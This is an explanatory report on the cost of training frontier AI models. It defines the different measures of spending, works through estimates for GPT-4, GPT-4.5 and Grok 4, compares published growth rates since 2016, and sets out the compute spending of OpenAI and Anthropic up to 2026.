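# Spending on frontier AI training: its growth so far and forecasts to 2050

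## The measures of spending and growth

An AI model such as GPT-4 consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers run an automatic procedure on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, using a large body of data to adjust the parameters until the model performs well. One continuous process of this kind is called a training run. The cost of the largest runs has grown by a factor of two to four every year for about a decade. Forecasts of its growth to 2050 range from under 10% a year to several-fold a year.

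The forecasts differ partly because forecasters disagree about technology and money, and partly because they use the same name for different measures or state growth in units that readers easily misread.

### Training runs, FLOP and frontier models

A company carries out many runs before it releases a model, and the final run produces the version it releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) define the final run to include both pre-training, where the model learns from broad data, and post-training, which shapes how it behaves. They exclude experiments, the generation of artificial training data, and models that are never released.

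The usual unit for the size of a run is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. (FLOP per second is a different thing, the speed of a chip.) When a developer reports its hardware, the total follows from a simple product:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It falls below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or for one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research group that tracks AI trends, puts it at around 30–50% for large runs. One of OpenAI's image models from 2020 took 2,500 chip-days to train, which is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP at a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second and 30% utilization.

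Training compute can also be estimated without hardware details, by counting about six operations per parameter for each piece of training text. For Meta's Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion pieces of text, this shortcut gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP and the hardware method gives 7.7 × 10²³, according to Epoch AI's *Records*. Estimates can agree this closely only when the developer publishes its details. For GPT-4, Epoch AI had to rely on secondhand reporting, and it gives estimates of that quality an error margin of about 31 times in either direction.

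A frontier model is one that was among the most compute-intensive at its release. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, set the cutoff at the top ten. Epoch AI has used two cutoffs, the top ten in its *Data on AI Models* (2025) and the top five in its field definitions, so two growth rates for "frontier models" may describe different sets of models. Regulators often prefer a fixed threshold, such as 10²⁵ FLOP, but models below the frontier soon exceed it too. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that about 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, while only 14 to 16 at any time would be within a factor of ten of the largest training run.

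### Five quantities called "AI spending"

The cluster cost is the full up-front price of the hardware on which a model trains. If a company buys 200,000 chips at $50,000 each, including each chip's share of the servers and networking, the cluster cost is $10 billion.

The company now trains one model on the whole cluster for 110 days. Afterwards the chips are still there and still useful, and it would be odd to charge all $10 billion to a single model. The amortized training cost is the share of the purchase price that the run uses up, plus the energy. Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip keeps about 72% of its value after a year, because newer chips offer more computing for the same money. For the length of a run they approximate the loss with a straight line:

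amortized hardware cost ≈ value at the start × (days of training ÷ 365) × 0.32

If the hypothetical cluster is new, it loses about $970 million in value over 110 days. Drawing 300 megawatts at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour adds about $60 million. The model therefore cost roughly $1 billion to train, on hardware that cost ten times as much. The gap can be wider for real models. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final run cost $40 million and its hardware $800 million, which is 20 times as much. The ratio depends on the age of the chips and the length of the run.

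Estimating cost from rental prices gives yet another figure. Denain and Wu convert a run's FLOP into chip-hours and multiply by an hourly price. The invented run took 528 million chip-hours, which would cost $2.1 billion at $4 an hour. Cottier and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in real data, where public cloud prices gave costs about twice as high on average as amortization did. They prefer amortization for frontier models because the largest developers own their chips or negotiate private rates.

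A company's whole research compute is what it spends on all the computing used to develop models. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this in 2024, with only a tenth going to the final runs of released models. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs accounted for 23% and 12%. If the $1 billion run is an eighth of the invented company's research compute, the total is $8 billion, some of it spent on other hardware.

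This ratio of eight or ten is higher than the one in Cottier and colleagues, who assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, but the two multipliers measure different things. Cottier and colleagues count the operations performed to develop one model, while Denain and Wu count a year's spending, including spending on research that led to no release. Experiments also yield fewer operations per dollar because chips sit idle between them. Neither multiplier includes staff costs, which made up 29–49% of the development cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail.

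Capital expenditure is a broader measure still. Epoch AI uses the purchases of property and equipment reported in company filings, which for a firm like Amazon include warehouses as well as data centres. They also include the chips that run models for customers. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) puts the planned 2026 total for four companies at around $650 billion, which combines training hardware with all their other capital spending.

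Finally, private investment is money that companies raise, not money they spend. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) defines it as private financing, such as venture capital, for AI companies that have received more than $1.5 million since 2013. In 2025 it made up $345 billion of the $582 billion in "corporate investment", which also includes mergers, minority stakes and public offerings. A merger may change a company's owner without any money being spent on chips.

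With invented figures for the last two quantities, the same company in the same year could truthfully report any of these amounts:

| Quantity | What it includes | Invented amount |
|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost of the final run | Hardware value used up in 110 days, plus energy | $1 billion |
| Whole research compute | All experiments and runs in the year | $8 billion |
| Cluster cost | Purchase price of the 200,000 chips, with servers and networking | $10 billion |
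| Private investment | Money raised from investors in the year | $25 billion |
| Capital expenditure | The cluster, other chips, buildings and all other long-lived assets | $60 billion |

The amounts overlap, so adding them together would be a mistake. Often, investors fund an AI developer, the developer pays rent to a cloud company, and the cloud company uses the rent to recover what it spent on chips, so the same dollar can appear in three sets of statistics.

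Cottier and colleagues recommend amortized cost for studying the economics of training and using models over time, and purchase price for judging who can afford to enter the field and how much money is at risk. For forecasts, it is most important to compare figures that use the same measure, because a prediction of a $1 billion training run can be equivalent to a prediction of a $10 billion cluster.

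### Four ways to state growth

Researchers state growth as a yearly multiplier, a percentage, a doubling time, or a number of orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. All four carry the same information. If spending multiplies by g each year, the conversions are those in the column headings here:

| Times per year (g) | Percent per year: 100 × (g − 1) | Doubling time in months: 12 × log 2 ÷ log g | OOM per year: log₁₀ g | Growth over ten years: g¹⁰ |
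|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | +10% | 87 | 0.04 | 2.6-fold |
| 2 | +100% | 12 | 0.30 | 1,024-fold |
| 2.4 | +140% | 9.5 | 0.38 | 6,300-fold |
| 3.16 | +216% | 7.2 | 0.50 | 100,000-fold |
| 3.5 | +250% | 6.6 | 0.54 | 276,000-fold |
| 5 | +400% | 5.2 | 0.70 | 9.8 million-fold |

The other measures convert back to g as 1 + (percentage / 100), 2^(12 / doubling time in months), or 10^(OOM figure). The row for 2.4 shows the growth rate that Cottier and colleagues measured for amortized training costs. At that rate, a $100 million run one year is followed by a $240 million run the next, an increase of $140 million, or 140%.

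Growth rates given as percentages cause the most confusion. Spending that grows 146% a year is multiplied by 2.46 each year, because the increase is added to the original 100%. A reader who multiplies by 1.46 instead will expect spending to rise 44-fold in ten years, when the correct figure is about 8,100-fold.

Expressing growth in OOMs turns multiplied rates into sums. The compute in a run equals the dollars spent on it times the FLOP that each dollar buys, so the growth of spending and the growth of price-performance (computing power per dollar of hardware) should together account for the growth of compute. In Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training costs grow 3.5 times a year (0.54 OOM) and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49 times a year (0.17 OOM). These add up to 0.71 OOM, close to the page's figure of 0.7 for training compute. The match is partly luck, because the three trends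 cover somewhat different periods. But the identity is sound, and a forecaster who projects only compute can use it to derive spending.

### Current and constant dollars

Current dollars are the sums people pay in a given year. Constant dollars remove inflation by expressing every sum in the prices of one chosen year. Cottier and colleagues use 2023 dollars. Our World in Data, which republishes their estimates, describes them as adjusted for inflation with the US consumer price index.

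Adjusting for inflation barely changes the growth rates of the past decade. With inflation at 3%, growth of 2.4 times a year in constant dollars is 2.47 times in current dollars. The adjustment matters a great deal for the slowest forecasts. At the same inflation rate, spending that rises 8% a year in current dollars grows more than sixfold between 2026 and 2050, but only about threefold in constant dollars.

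Forecasts that limit spending to a share of the world economy also depend on how output is measured. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output at $118 trillion in 2025 and projects $158 trillion for 2031. Output would therefore grow 5% a year in current dollars, about twice the IMF's projected real rate at market exchange rates. The IMF values 2026 output at $126 trillion using market exchange rates and $223 trillion using purchasing power parity, which corrects for the lower price of local goods in poorer countries. Market rates are the better comparison for AI chips, which sell at much the same dollar price everywhere.

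### Why no measured rate can last to 2050

World output is about $120 trillion a year, which is 120,000 times the cost of a $1 billion training run, or 5.08 orders of magnitude (OOM) more. If the cost of a run grows 2.4 times a year, it rises by 0.38 OOM annually, so one run would cost as much as today's world output in a little over 13 years (5.08 / 0.38 = 13.4). At 3.5 times a year, it would take about nine years. If growth of 2.4 times a year continued from $1 billion in 2026 until 2050, a run would cost 11,000 times today's world output.

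Changing the assumptions moves the crossing date very little. If world output grows 3% a year, the crossing comes about six months later. Valuing output at purchasing power parity adds less than a year. A starting value ten times lower adds 2.6 years, and using the cluster cost, which is ten times higher in the invented example, makes the date earlier by the same amount. Even if advanced AI raised the growth of world output to 30% a year from now on, ten times its usual pace, training cost growing 2.4 times a year would overtake output in 19 years, still before 2050.

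The practical limit is much lower than world output, so earlier writers used lower thresholds. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* asked when a run would cost $233 billion, about 1% of US output in 2021. At growth of 2.4 times a year, the cost would rise from $1 billion to that sum in just over six years. Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing power, warned in 2023 that by around the mid-2030s the hardware for one model could in theory cost more than US GDP. He told Fortune (2024) that at 1% of GDP, "the capabilities need to be quite good."

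By the same arithmetic, if the cost of a training run starts at $1 billion in 2026 and world output grows 3% a year, that cost can multiply by no more than about 1.7 a year on average to stay below world output in 2050. To stay below 1% of output, it must multiply by less than about 1.4 a year. Both limits are well below any growth rate in the recent record.

Every forecast to 2050 therefore includes a slowdown, stated or implied. *Slowdown After 2028* says explicitly that funding cannot sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Other forecasters cap the cost of a single training run at a share of national or world output, so that once spending reaches the cap, it grows only as fast as the economy. A forecaster can also assume a low growth rate from the first year, which puts the whole slowdown at the start.

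## How fast training costs have grown since 2016

The amortized cost of a frontier training run has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, according to Cottier and colleagues, who estimated the costs of about forty models individually. Other published estimates range from 1.6 to 3.5 a year, mostly because researchers include different models and start counting in different years.

### Pricing a training run

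Cottier and colleagues started from a database of 796 notable models, meaning those that advanced the state of the art, drew many citations or users, or were historically important. They kept the 276 that appeared between October 2015 and December 2023 and had an estimate of training compute, then selected every model that ranked in the top ten for compute at its release. The first version of their paper had 45 such models. The revised version has 41 and leaves out fine-tuned versions of models already on the list to avoid counting any cost twice.

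The cost estimate for each model draws on the developer's publication for the type of chip, the number of chips, the length of the run and the utilization. Developers often omit some of these details, but the method mainly requires chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. Dividing an estimate of the training compute by the speed each chip achieved gives chip-hours directly.

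The next input is the purchase price of a chip. Cottier and colleagues multiplied this price by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, and by a further 1.23 to cover the network that connects the servers. Google does not sell its chips, called TPUs, so the researchers had to estimate their price. For the fourth generation, they estimated $2,203 a chip from manufacturing costs and $12,119 from the price of comparable Nvidia chips. They used the geometric mean of the two, about $5,200.

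The paper sets the chips' yearly loss of value at 0.14 OOM, based on how quickly price-performance improves. A chip that has been available for some time is therefore worth less when training begins:

start value per chip = purchase cost per chip ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

The hardware cost of a run is the value the chips lose during it. The straight-line formula given earlier calculates this loss. When the days of training are unknown, the formula uses each chip's start value multiplied by chip-hours ÷ 8,760 (the hours in a year). The 0.32 in the formula is 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10. The chips' value actually falls along a curve, but for a run lasting a full year the straight line gives a loss of 32% and the curve 28%, which is a small error compared with the others in the estimate.

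Energy comes last:

energy cost = electricity price × rated power per chip × share of rated power drawn × data-centre overhead × chip-hours

Rated power here includes each chip's share of its server. Cottier and colleagues assume that Nvidia chips draw 75% of their rated power on average and TPUs 43%. Cooling and power distribution add 10% in the data centres of the largest companies and 25% elsewhere.

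The cloud method replaces all of these steps with multiplying chip-hours by a rental price. The researchers used the price for a three-year commitment because cloud companies, when asked for quotes, offered large discounts on the list price. The rental price already covers electricity, networking and the cloud company's profit. For the cluster cost, the researchers multiplied the purchase cost per chip by the number of chips, ignoring depreciation and the length of the run. Training for twice as long on the same chips therefore doubles the amortized and cloud costs but doesn't change the cluster cost.

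### GPT-4 as a worked example

Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's cluster cost $800 million and its final training run $40 million. Their inputs are enough to reproduce most of the calculation that links the two figures. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022, reportedly on Nvidia's A100 chips, which cost about $15,000 each in 2020. The calculation below also assumes a run of 90 days, 0.8 kilowatts of rated power per chip and electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour.

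| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per chip, with server and network | $15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 | $30,600 |
| Number of chips | $800 million ÷ $30,600 | about 26,000 |
| Cluster's value when training began | $800 million ÷ 10^(0.14 × 1.75) | $455 million |
| Value lost in 90 days | $455 million × (90 ÷ 365) × 0.32 | $36 million |
| Electricity | 56 million chip-hours × 0.66 kW × $0.08 | $3 million |
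| Cost of the final run | $36 million + $3 million | $39 million |

The server factor of 1.66 is the paper's figure for the A100. The 1.75 years run from August 2020, three months after the chip's release, to May 2022. The 0.66 kilowatts are the rated 0.8 kilowatts reduced to 75% and then raised by 10% for overhead.

The result can be checked against the model's compute, which Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, so 26,000 of them would have needed 33% utilization to do that much computation in 90 days, which is within the usual range for large runs. The figures are therefore consistent with one another, but they probably rest on the same secondhand reports about OpenAI's hardware and would all be wrong if those reports are.

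Training GPT-4 cost one-twentieth as much as its cluster because the chips had lost more than 40% of their value before training began, and the run used up only 8% of what remained. If OpenAI had trained the same model on newly released chips at the same prices, the hardware cost would have been about $64 million.

The $40 million covers only the final run. To include experiments, failed attempts and evaluation, Cottier and colleagues multiply it by a factor with a median of 2.2, which brings GPT-4's hardware cost to about $90 million. The evidence for that factor is limited. The developers of OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3, put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. In the project that produced BLOOM, an openly developed language model, the smaller models took about 63% of the compute. The smaller versions of GPT-3 account for at least 14% of the compute,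 and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much went on failed runs.

### The growth rate and its uncertainty

To find the growth rate, Cottier and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's cost against its publication date and fitted a straight line. The slope is the number of OOMs per year. They repeated this for each way of measuring cost, and these are the results in the revised paper:

| Measure | Estimates | Growth per year | 90% interval |
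|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized hardware and energy | 41 | 2.4 times | 2.0 to 2.9 |
| The same, without models trained on TPUs | 22 | 3.0 times | 2.4 to 3.7 |
| Cloud rental | 36 | 2.5 times | 2.1 to 3.1 |
| Cluster cost | 40 | 2.5 times | 2.1 to 3.0 |

The first version, by Cottier and colleagues, gave the same central figure of 2.4, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. The revised interval of 2.0 to 2.9 is a 90% interval. At 95%, it would run from about 1.9 to 3.0, so the revision made the estimate hardly any more precise. The remaining uncertainty compounds over time. Over eight years, growth of 2.0 times a year multiplies costs by 256, while growth of 2.9 times a year multiplies them by about 5,000.

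The costs of individual models are much less certain than the growth trend. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the true amortized cost of a model trained on Nvidia chips could be 0.3 to 4 times their figure, which for GPT-4 means $12 million to $160 million. For TPUs the range is 0.2 to 5 times. An error that affects every model equally, such as a wrong depreciation rate, raises or lowers all the estimates without changing the growth rate. When the researchers varied the depreciation rate between 0.10 and 0.18 orders of magnitude a year, costs changed by 10–15% on average and the growth rate did not change significantly. Changing the assumed dates of purchase and training had a similarly small effect.

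Few developers publish enough data to check the estimates. Meta's training log for OPT-175B gives a price of $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million. The cloud method gave $1.5 million for that run and the amortized method $700,000. For BLOOM, the final run's share of the project's energy use suggests a cost of about $1.2 million, between an amortized estimate of $0.8–0.9 million and a cloud estimate of about $2 million. The amortized figure is too low in both cases. Two cases are too few to establish a general bias, but Cottier and colleagues also say their absolute figures may be too low.

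Including models trained on TPUs affects the estimated growth rate more than any of the assumptions about depreciation. Google's Gemini Ultra used over twice as much compute as GPT-4, yet the estimated cost of its final run is only $30 million. This is partly because Google avoids Nvidia's markup by designing its own chips, and partly because the formula wrote off more than half of the chips' value before training began. Without the TPU models, the growth rate rises from 2.4 to 3.0 times a year, the only variation in the table that the researchers found statistically significant.

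Cluster costs have grown by 2.5 times a year, faster than the growth in amortized cost implies. Amortized cost has grown by 2.4 times a year, partly because training runs have become about 1.2 times longer each year. Longer runs don't raise the cluster cost, so it should have grown by only about 2.0 times a year (2.4 ÷ 1.2). Cottier and colleagues attribute the gap to the different models in the two samples. If so, changing a few models can shift the estimated growth rate by as much as 0.5.

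### Where the money goes

Averaged over the models in the study, chips account for 44% of the cost of a final training run. The rest of the server accounts for 29%, the network between servers for 17% and energy for 9%.

The proportions change when staff and experiments are included, as Cottier and colleagues did for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Staff then account for 29–49% of the total, servers 15–22%, networking 9–13%, energy 2–6%, and chips roughly a quarter. The staff figures are the weakest part of the study. The researchers counted the contributors named in each model's publication, assumed that a typical contributor spent a fifth of their working time on the model, and used a median annual compensation of $330,000. Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share partly because its report credits 941 people, compared with 284 for GPT-4. Excluding equity, which is hard to value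 at a young firm, reduces the staff share to 19–33%.

The staff share of development cost barely changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, even though hardware spending over all of development rose from $4 million to $90 million. Staff spending must therefore have grown nearly as fast, so the growth rate of compute spending would be a fair guide to the growth of total development cost. That inference rests on only two models, and Cottier and colleagues warn against extrapolating from it.

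### The forecast of $1 billion by 2027

The paper's best-known forecast is that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost $1.1 billion by the start of 2027 if costs kept growing 2.4 times a year. The calculation starts with GPT-4, which appeared in March 2023 and cost $40 million, and applies 3.8 years of growth ($40 million × 2.4^3.8). The ends of the 90% interval for the growth rate give about $560 million and $2.3 billion.

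The starting value adds much more uncertainty. If GPT-4 really cost $80 million, the trend would reach $1 billion almost ten months sooner. GPT-4 was also well above the fitted line, so starting the forecast from it means assuming that the most expensive model in 2027 will be just as far above the line. Cottier and colleagues noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had spoken in April 2024 of runs costing close to $1 billion that year, well ahead of their trend.

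### How the choice of models and years changes the rate

A year before that paper, Ben Cottier published a study for Epoch AI that found two very different growth rates in a single dataset. It covered 124 machine-learning systems from 2009 to 2022. Cottier had hardware details for only some of them, so he estimated cost from compute:

hardware cost = training compute ÷ (FLOP per second per dollar × utilization × seconds of hardware life)

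He assumed a utilization of 35% and a hardware life of two years. He first used the general trend for graphics chips, whose price-performance doubled about every 2.5 years, and then repeated the calculation with actual prices for the 48 systems trained on identifiable Nvidia chips. Combining the two approaches, he estimated that costs grew by 0.49 OOM a year, or 3.1 times, for all systems. For the 25 "large-scale" systems since late 2015, they grew by only 0.2 OOM a year, or 1.6 times. Over ten years, the faster rate multiplies costs by almost 80,000 and the slower one by 100. The choice between the two rates mattered because Epoch AI drew on these results for a forecasting model later in 2023.

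The slow rate is due in large part to a few Go-playing programs that DeepMind built in 2016 and 2017. AlphaGo Zero cost an estimated $1.5 million by this method, more than a thousand times the average for its date, and no other system cost more for about four years. Such expensive systems near the start of the period make later growth look slow. The effect also appears in the full dataset, where costs grew 0.44 OOM a year (2.8 times) from September 2015, but 0.58 OOM a year (3.8 times) from late October 2017, just after the last AlphaGo system.

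The rest came from the definition of "large-scale", which picked out systems that used unusually large amounts of compute compared with the general trend of their time. When Cottier and colleagues tried a similar rule in 2024, it set an artificial lower limit on the sample and excluded many of the cheaper early models, which flattened the trend. They chose the top-ten rule partly because it does not depend on data about models outside the frontier. The growth rate was much the same when they used the top three, five or twenty models instead.

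Cottier's 2023 study for Epoch AI concluded that spending on the most expensive training runs was growing significantly more slowly than spending on notable systems in general, at about 0.2 OOM a year. The study acknowledged that this could not continue for long, because the other systems would overtake the largest ones. It projected that the average large-scale system would cost $80 million by 2030, with a 90% interval of $6 million to $700 million. GPT-4 came out six weeks after the study and cost half that central figure. The comparison is rough, because the 2023 study and a later one can differ by a factor of two or three on the same model: GPT-3 cost about $700,000 by the 2023 method and $2 million by the later one, while AlphaGo Zero cost $1.5 million and $600,000. But the later method's estimates alone also contradict the slow rate. By that method, GPT-4 cost 13 times as much as PaLM,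 a Google language model released eleven months earlier. Such a rise would take more than five years at 0.2 OOM a year, so that rate describes the frontier poorly, at least after 2022.

According to Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, training costs are growing 3.5 times a year. The dashboard does not list the dates or models behind that figure. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national access to AI that cites the dashboard, says the figure covers 2020 onwards and measures the amortized hardware and energy cost of the final training run. The dashboard's trend for training compute also begins in 2020 and uses the five largest language models at any time, so the cost figure may well describe the same group, though Epoch AI does not say so there. The figure of 2.4 times a year begins in 2016 and includes image models and game-playing programs.

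The measured growth rate depends on the starting year because costs did not rise steadily. In Epoch AI's model-by-model table, the most expensive training run of 2017 was AlphaGo Zero, at $600,000. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, cost $4 million in December 2019. Almost three years later the record was only $5 million, for GPT-3.5, which is growth of about 8% a year. GPT-4 then raised the record eightfold in four months.

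A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all 59 costs in that table gives growth of about 2.8 times a year. For the 38 models since January 2020, the rate is about 4.6. Some of the earlier models in this group make the line steeper because they cost only a few thousand dollars by the paper's method, even though they used a lot of compute for their time. The most expensive models alone give a lower rate of 2.9 times a year, from GPT-3 at $2 million in May 2020 to xAI's Grok 4 at $500 million in July 2025. Epoch AI's published figure of 3.5 lies between these two results. All three rates are above 2.4, so growth since 2020 has very probably been faster than the average since 2016, but the exact rate depends on how many models the sample includes besides the most expensive ones.

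### Checking costs against compute

Training compute offers a partly separate check on spending growth. Epoch AI estimates that spending grows 3.5 times a year and price-performance improves 1.49 times a year, which implies that compute should grow about 5 times a year (3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2). Epoch AI's measured rate since 2020 is also 5 times a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. But the price-performance figure begins only in 2023, and it is an average over all spending on AI chips each quarter, including chips not used for training. Price-performance also improved unevenly. It hardly moved until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Chips also take time to install, so a purchase affects training runs only later.

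*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) quotes an earlier version of the dashboard, in which price-performance improved by a factor of 1.37 a year. At that rate the product is 4.8, which fits the compute trend just as well, so the check cannot show which price-performance figure is right. It does limit how fast spending could have grown. If compute grew by a factor of 4 to 6 a year and price-performance by 1.37 to 1.49, spending grew by a factor of 2.7 to 4.4 a year, so 2.4 is too low for the period since 2020.

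For the longer period, growth in spending and price-performance at first seems too slow to account for the growth in compute. Spending growth of 2.4 times a year and the depreciation study's price-performance growth of 0.14 OOM (1.38 times) a year would together raise compute by only 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends*, a dashboard from June 2024, gives 4 to 5 times a year for 2010 to May 2024, with similar growth among frontier models. The middle of that range leaves a gap of about 1.36 times a year, or nearly twelvefold over eight years.

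Number formats probably explain most of it. The 1.38 figure is for chips doing arithmetic on 32-bit numbers. During these years developers moved to 16-bit numbers, which are less precise but good enough for training, and chipmakers added circuits designed for them. Epoch AI attributes a further tenfold gain in performance to this change, and Cottier and colleagues state that their price-performance rate excludes such one-time improvements. If most of the switch happened within the eight years, the two sides roughly balance. Google's low-cost TPUs may account for some of the remainder.

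This may also help explain why spending growth rose after 2020 while compute growth changed much less. A developer who has already switched to 16-bit numbers cannot get the same gain again and has to buy more chips to keep compute growing at the old pace. Formats with fewer bits offer further gains, but each is also a one-time improvement.

### OpenAI's 2018 estimate and its replacement

Until 2022, the standard estimate of compute growth was far higher. In "AI and Compute", published by OpenAI in 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing 11.5-fold a year. In 2022, Jaime Sevilla and five colleagues used about ten times as much data in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* and found that compute doubled about every six months, or grew 4-fold a year. Over five years, compute would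 grow about 200,000-fold at the older rate and about 1,000-fold at the newer one.

Later measurements have stayed close to the 2022 result. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of notable models had grown 4.4 times a year since 2010, and attributed most of that growth to increased spending. Among frontier models since 2018, the growing number of chips in each cluster probably contributed most, but longer runs and faster chips were also important.

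In 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, forecast training costs by combining the 3.4-month doubling time with price-performance that doubled every four years. According to Epoch AI's 2023 study, this implied that the cost of the largest run was growing about tenfold a year and would roughly equal US GDP by 2027. They started from an estimate of $450 million for the most expensive run of 2021, which they got by projecting the same trend forward from 2018–2019. Cottier thought it 70% likely that the real figure was below $45 million. The most expensive 2021 model in Epoch AI's table is Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model from Microsoft and Nvidia, at $4 million.

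## What is being spent, 2024 to 2026

The most expensive training run with a published cost estimate is the final run for Grok 4, at about $490 million. xAI released the model in July 2025. No frontier model released in 2026 has a public cost estimate. The data are better for broader totals, such as OpenAI's spending on all its computing or the cloud companies' spending on data centres. Most of these totals have grown two- to fourfold a year since 2024.

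The table shows spending in current dollars and computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed.

| Quantity | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive final run, by year of training or release | GPT-4.5, about $390 million | Grok 4, about $490 million | No estimate |
| OpenAI's research compute | $4–5 billion | $8.3 billion | No figure |
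| All of OpenAI's compute | $5.8–6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | $50 billion planned |
| All of Anthropic's compute | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion | About $19 billion in nine months |
| Largest AI data centre | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 470,000 | 1.5 million |
| Capital expenditure of nine cloud companies | No figure | About $465 billion | $957 billion forecast |
| Private investment in AI companies | $151 billion | $345 billion | No figure |

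### The most expensive final runs

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 but probably trained it between May and September 2024. Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster than about the number of operations, so it priced the run directly from chip-hours. Partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, it put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. It assumed that the run lasted 90 to 165 days and that an hour on one chip cost $1.50 to $3. Taking the geometric middle of each range gives:

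63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 = $390 million

Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. If the three inputs vary independently, there is about an 80% chance that the true cost is between $200 million and $750 million. That range is too wide to show whether Grok 4 cost more.

Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, based on xAI's public statements about Grok 3 and about how far it had scaled up training since. At a rental price of about $2 an hour, that comes to $490 million. Counting the chips' loss of value and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity instead of rent gives the same median estimate, with electricity making up about $40 million of it.

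In the older data, the rental method gave costs about twice as high as amortization, so the agreement between them is new, and it makes Grok 4 easier to compare with GPT-4.5. It doesn't make the estimate much more reliable, because both methods depend on the same chip-hours, and Epoch AI calls xAI's statements "often vague". The chip-hours also don't quite fit the compute estimate. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To do that much in 246 million chip-hours, H100s working with 16-bit numbers would need about 57% utilization, more than large runs usually achieve. Either xAI did some of the work in a faster 8-bit format or one of the two estimates is off.

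Even so, Grok 4's cost was above the long-run trend. Growth of 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million would have reached about $310 million by July 2025. But Grok 4 cost well below the figure of close to $1 billion that Dario Amodei predicted for a run in 2024. He also expected runs of up to $10 billion within the following two years, according to Cottier and colleagues. The best estimate for the largest known run of 2024 is less than $500 million, and no public estimate for any run is close to $10 billion.

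Almost no training cost estimates are available for 2026. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the highest cost in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026. It is roughly ten times GPT-4's, still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and about the level Grok 4 reached a year earlier. The chart includes only models whose cost someone can estimate, and the largest developers now disclose very little about training, so this does not show that spending has paused.

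### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend on computing

Companies reveal more about their total computing bills, because investors want to know them. OpenAI's figures for 2024 come from documents it showed investors that September, which journalists later reported on. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users) and $1 billion for research compute "amortized over multiple years". Epoch AI assumed that the research item was spread over two years and doubled it to $2 billion, which brought research and training compute to $5 billion and the total to $6.8 billion. Stanford HAI's total of $5.8 billion matches the documents without the doubling. Both totals include OpenAI's own projection for the last quarter of 2024.

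OpenAI's total compute spending reached $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's chart, with $8.3 billion for research and training and $8 billion for inference. The total grew 2.4- to 2.8-fold from 2024, depending on which 2024 figure is used. Spending on research compute grew only 1.7- to 2.1-fold, while spending on inference more than quadrupled. Using growth in the total to estimate growth in training spending would therefore have produced a considerable overestimate, at least for that year.

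OpenAI also spends much less on research compute than it reports as research and development. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, puts the company's total spending in 2025 at $34 billion, against revenue of $13 billion. About $19 billion of the spending went on research and development, according to 财联社's *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same audited accounts. If the compute figure is right, more than half of the $19 billion went on other things, presumably mostly staff pay and company shares for staff.

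Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The figure is planned spending and covers inference as well as research.

Anthropic's figures for 2026 are firmer because the company has filed to go public. It spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first six months, more than the $6.8 billion for all of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In the third quarter, it spent nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

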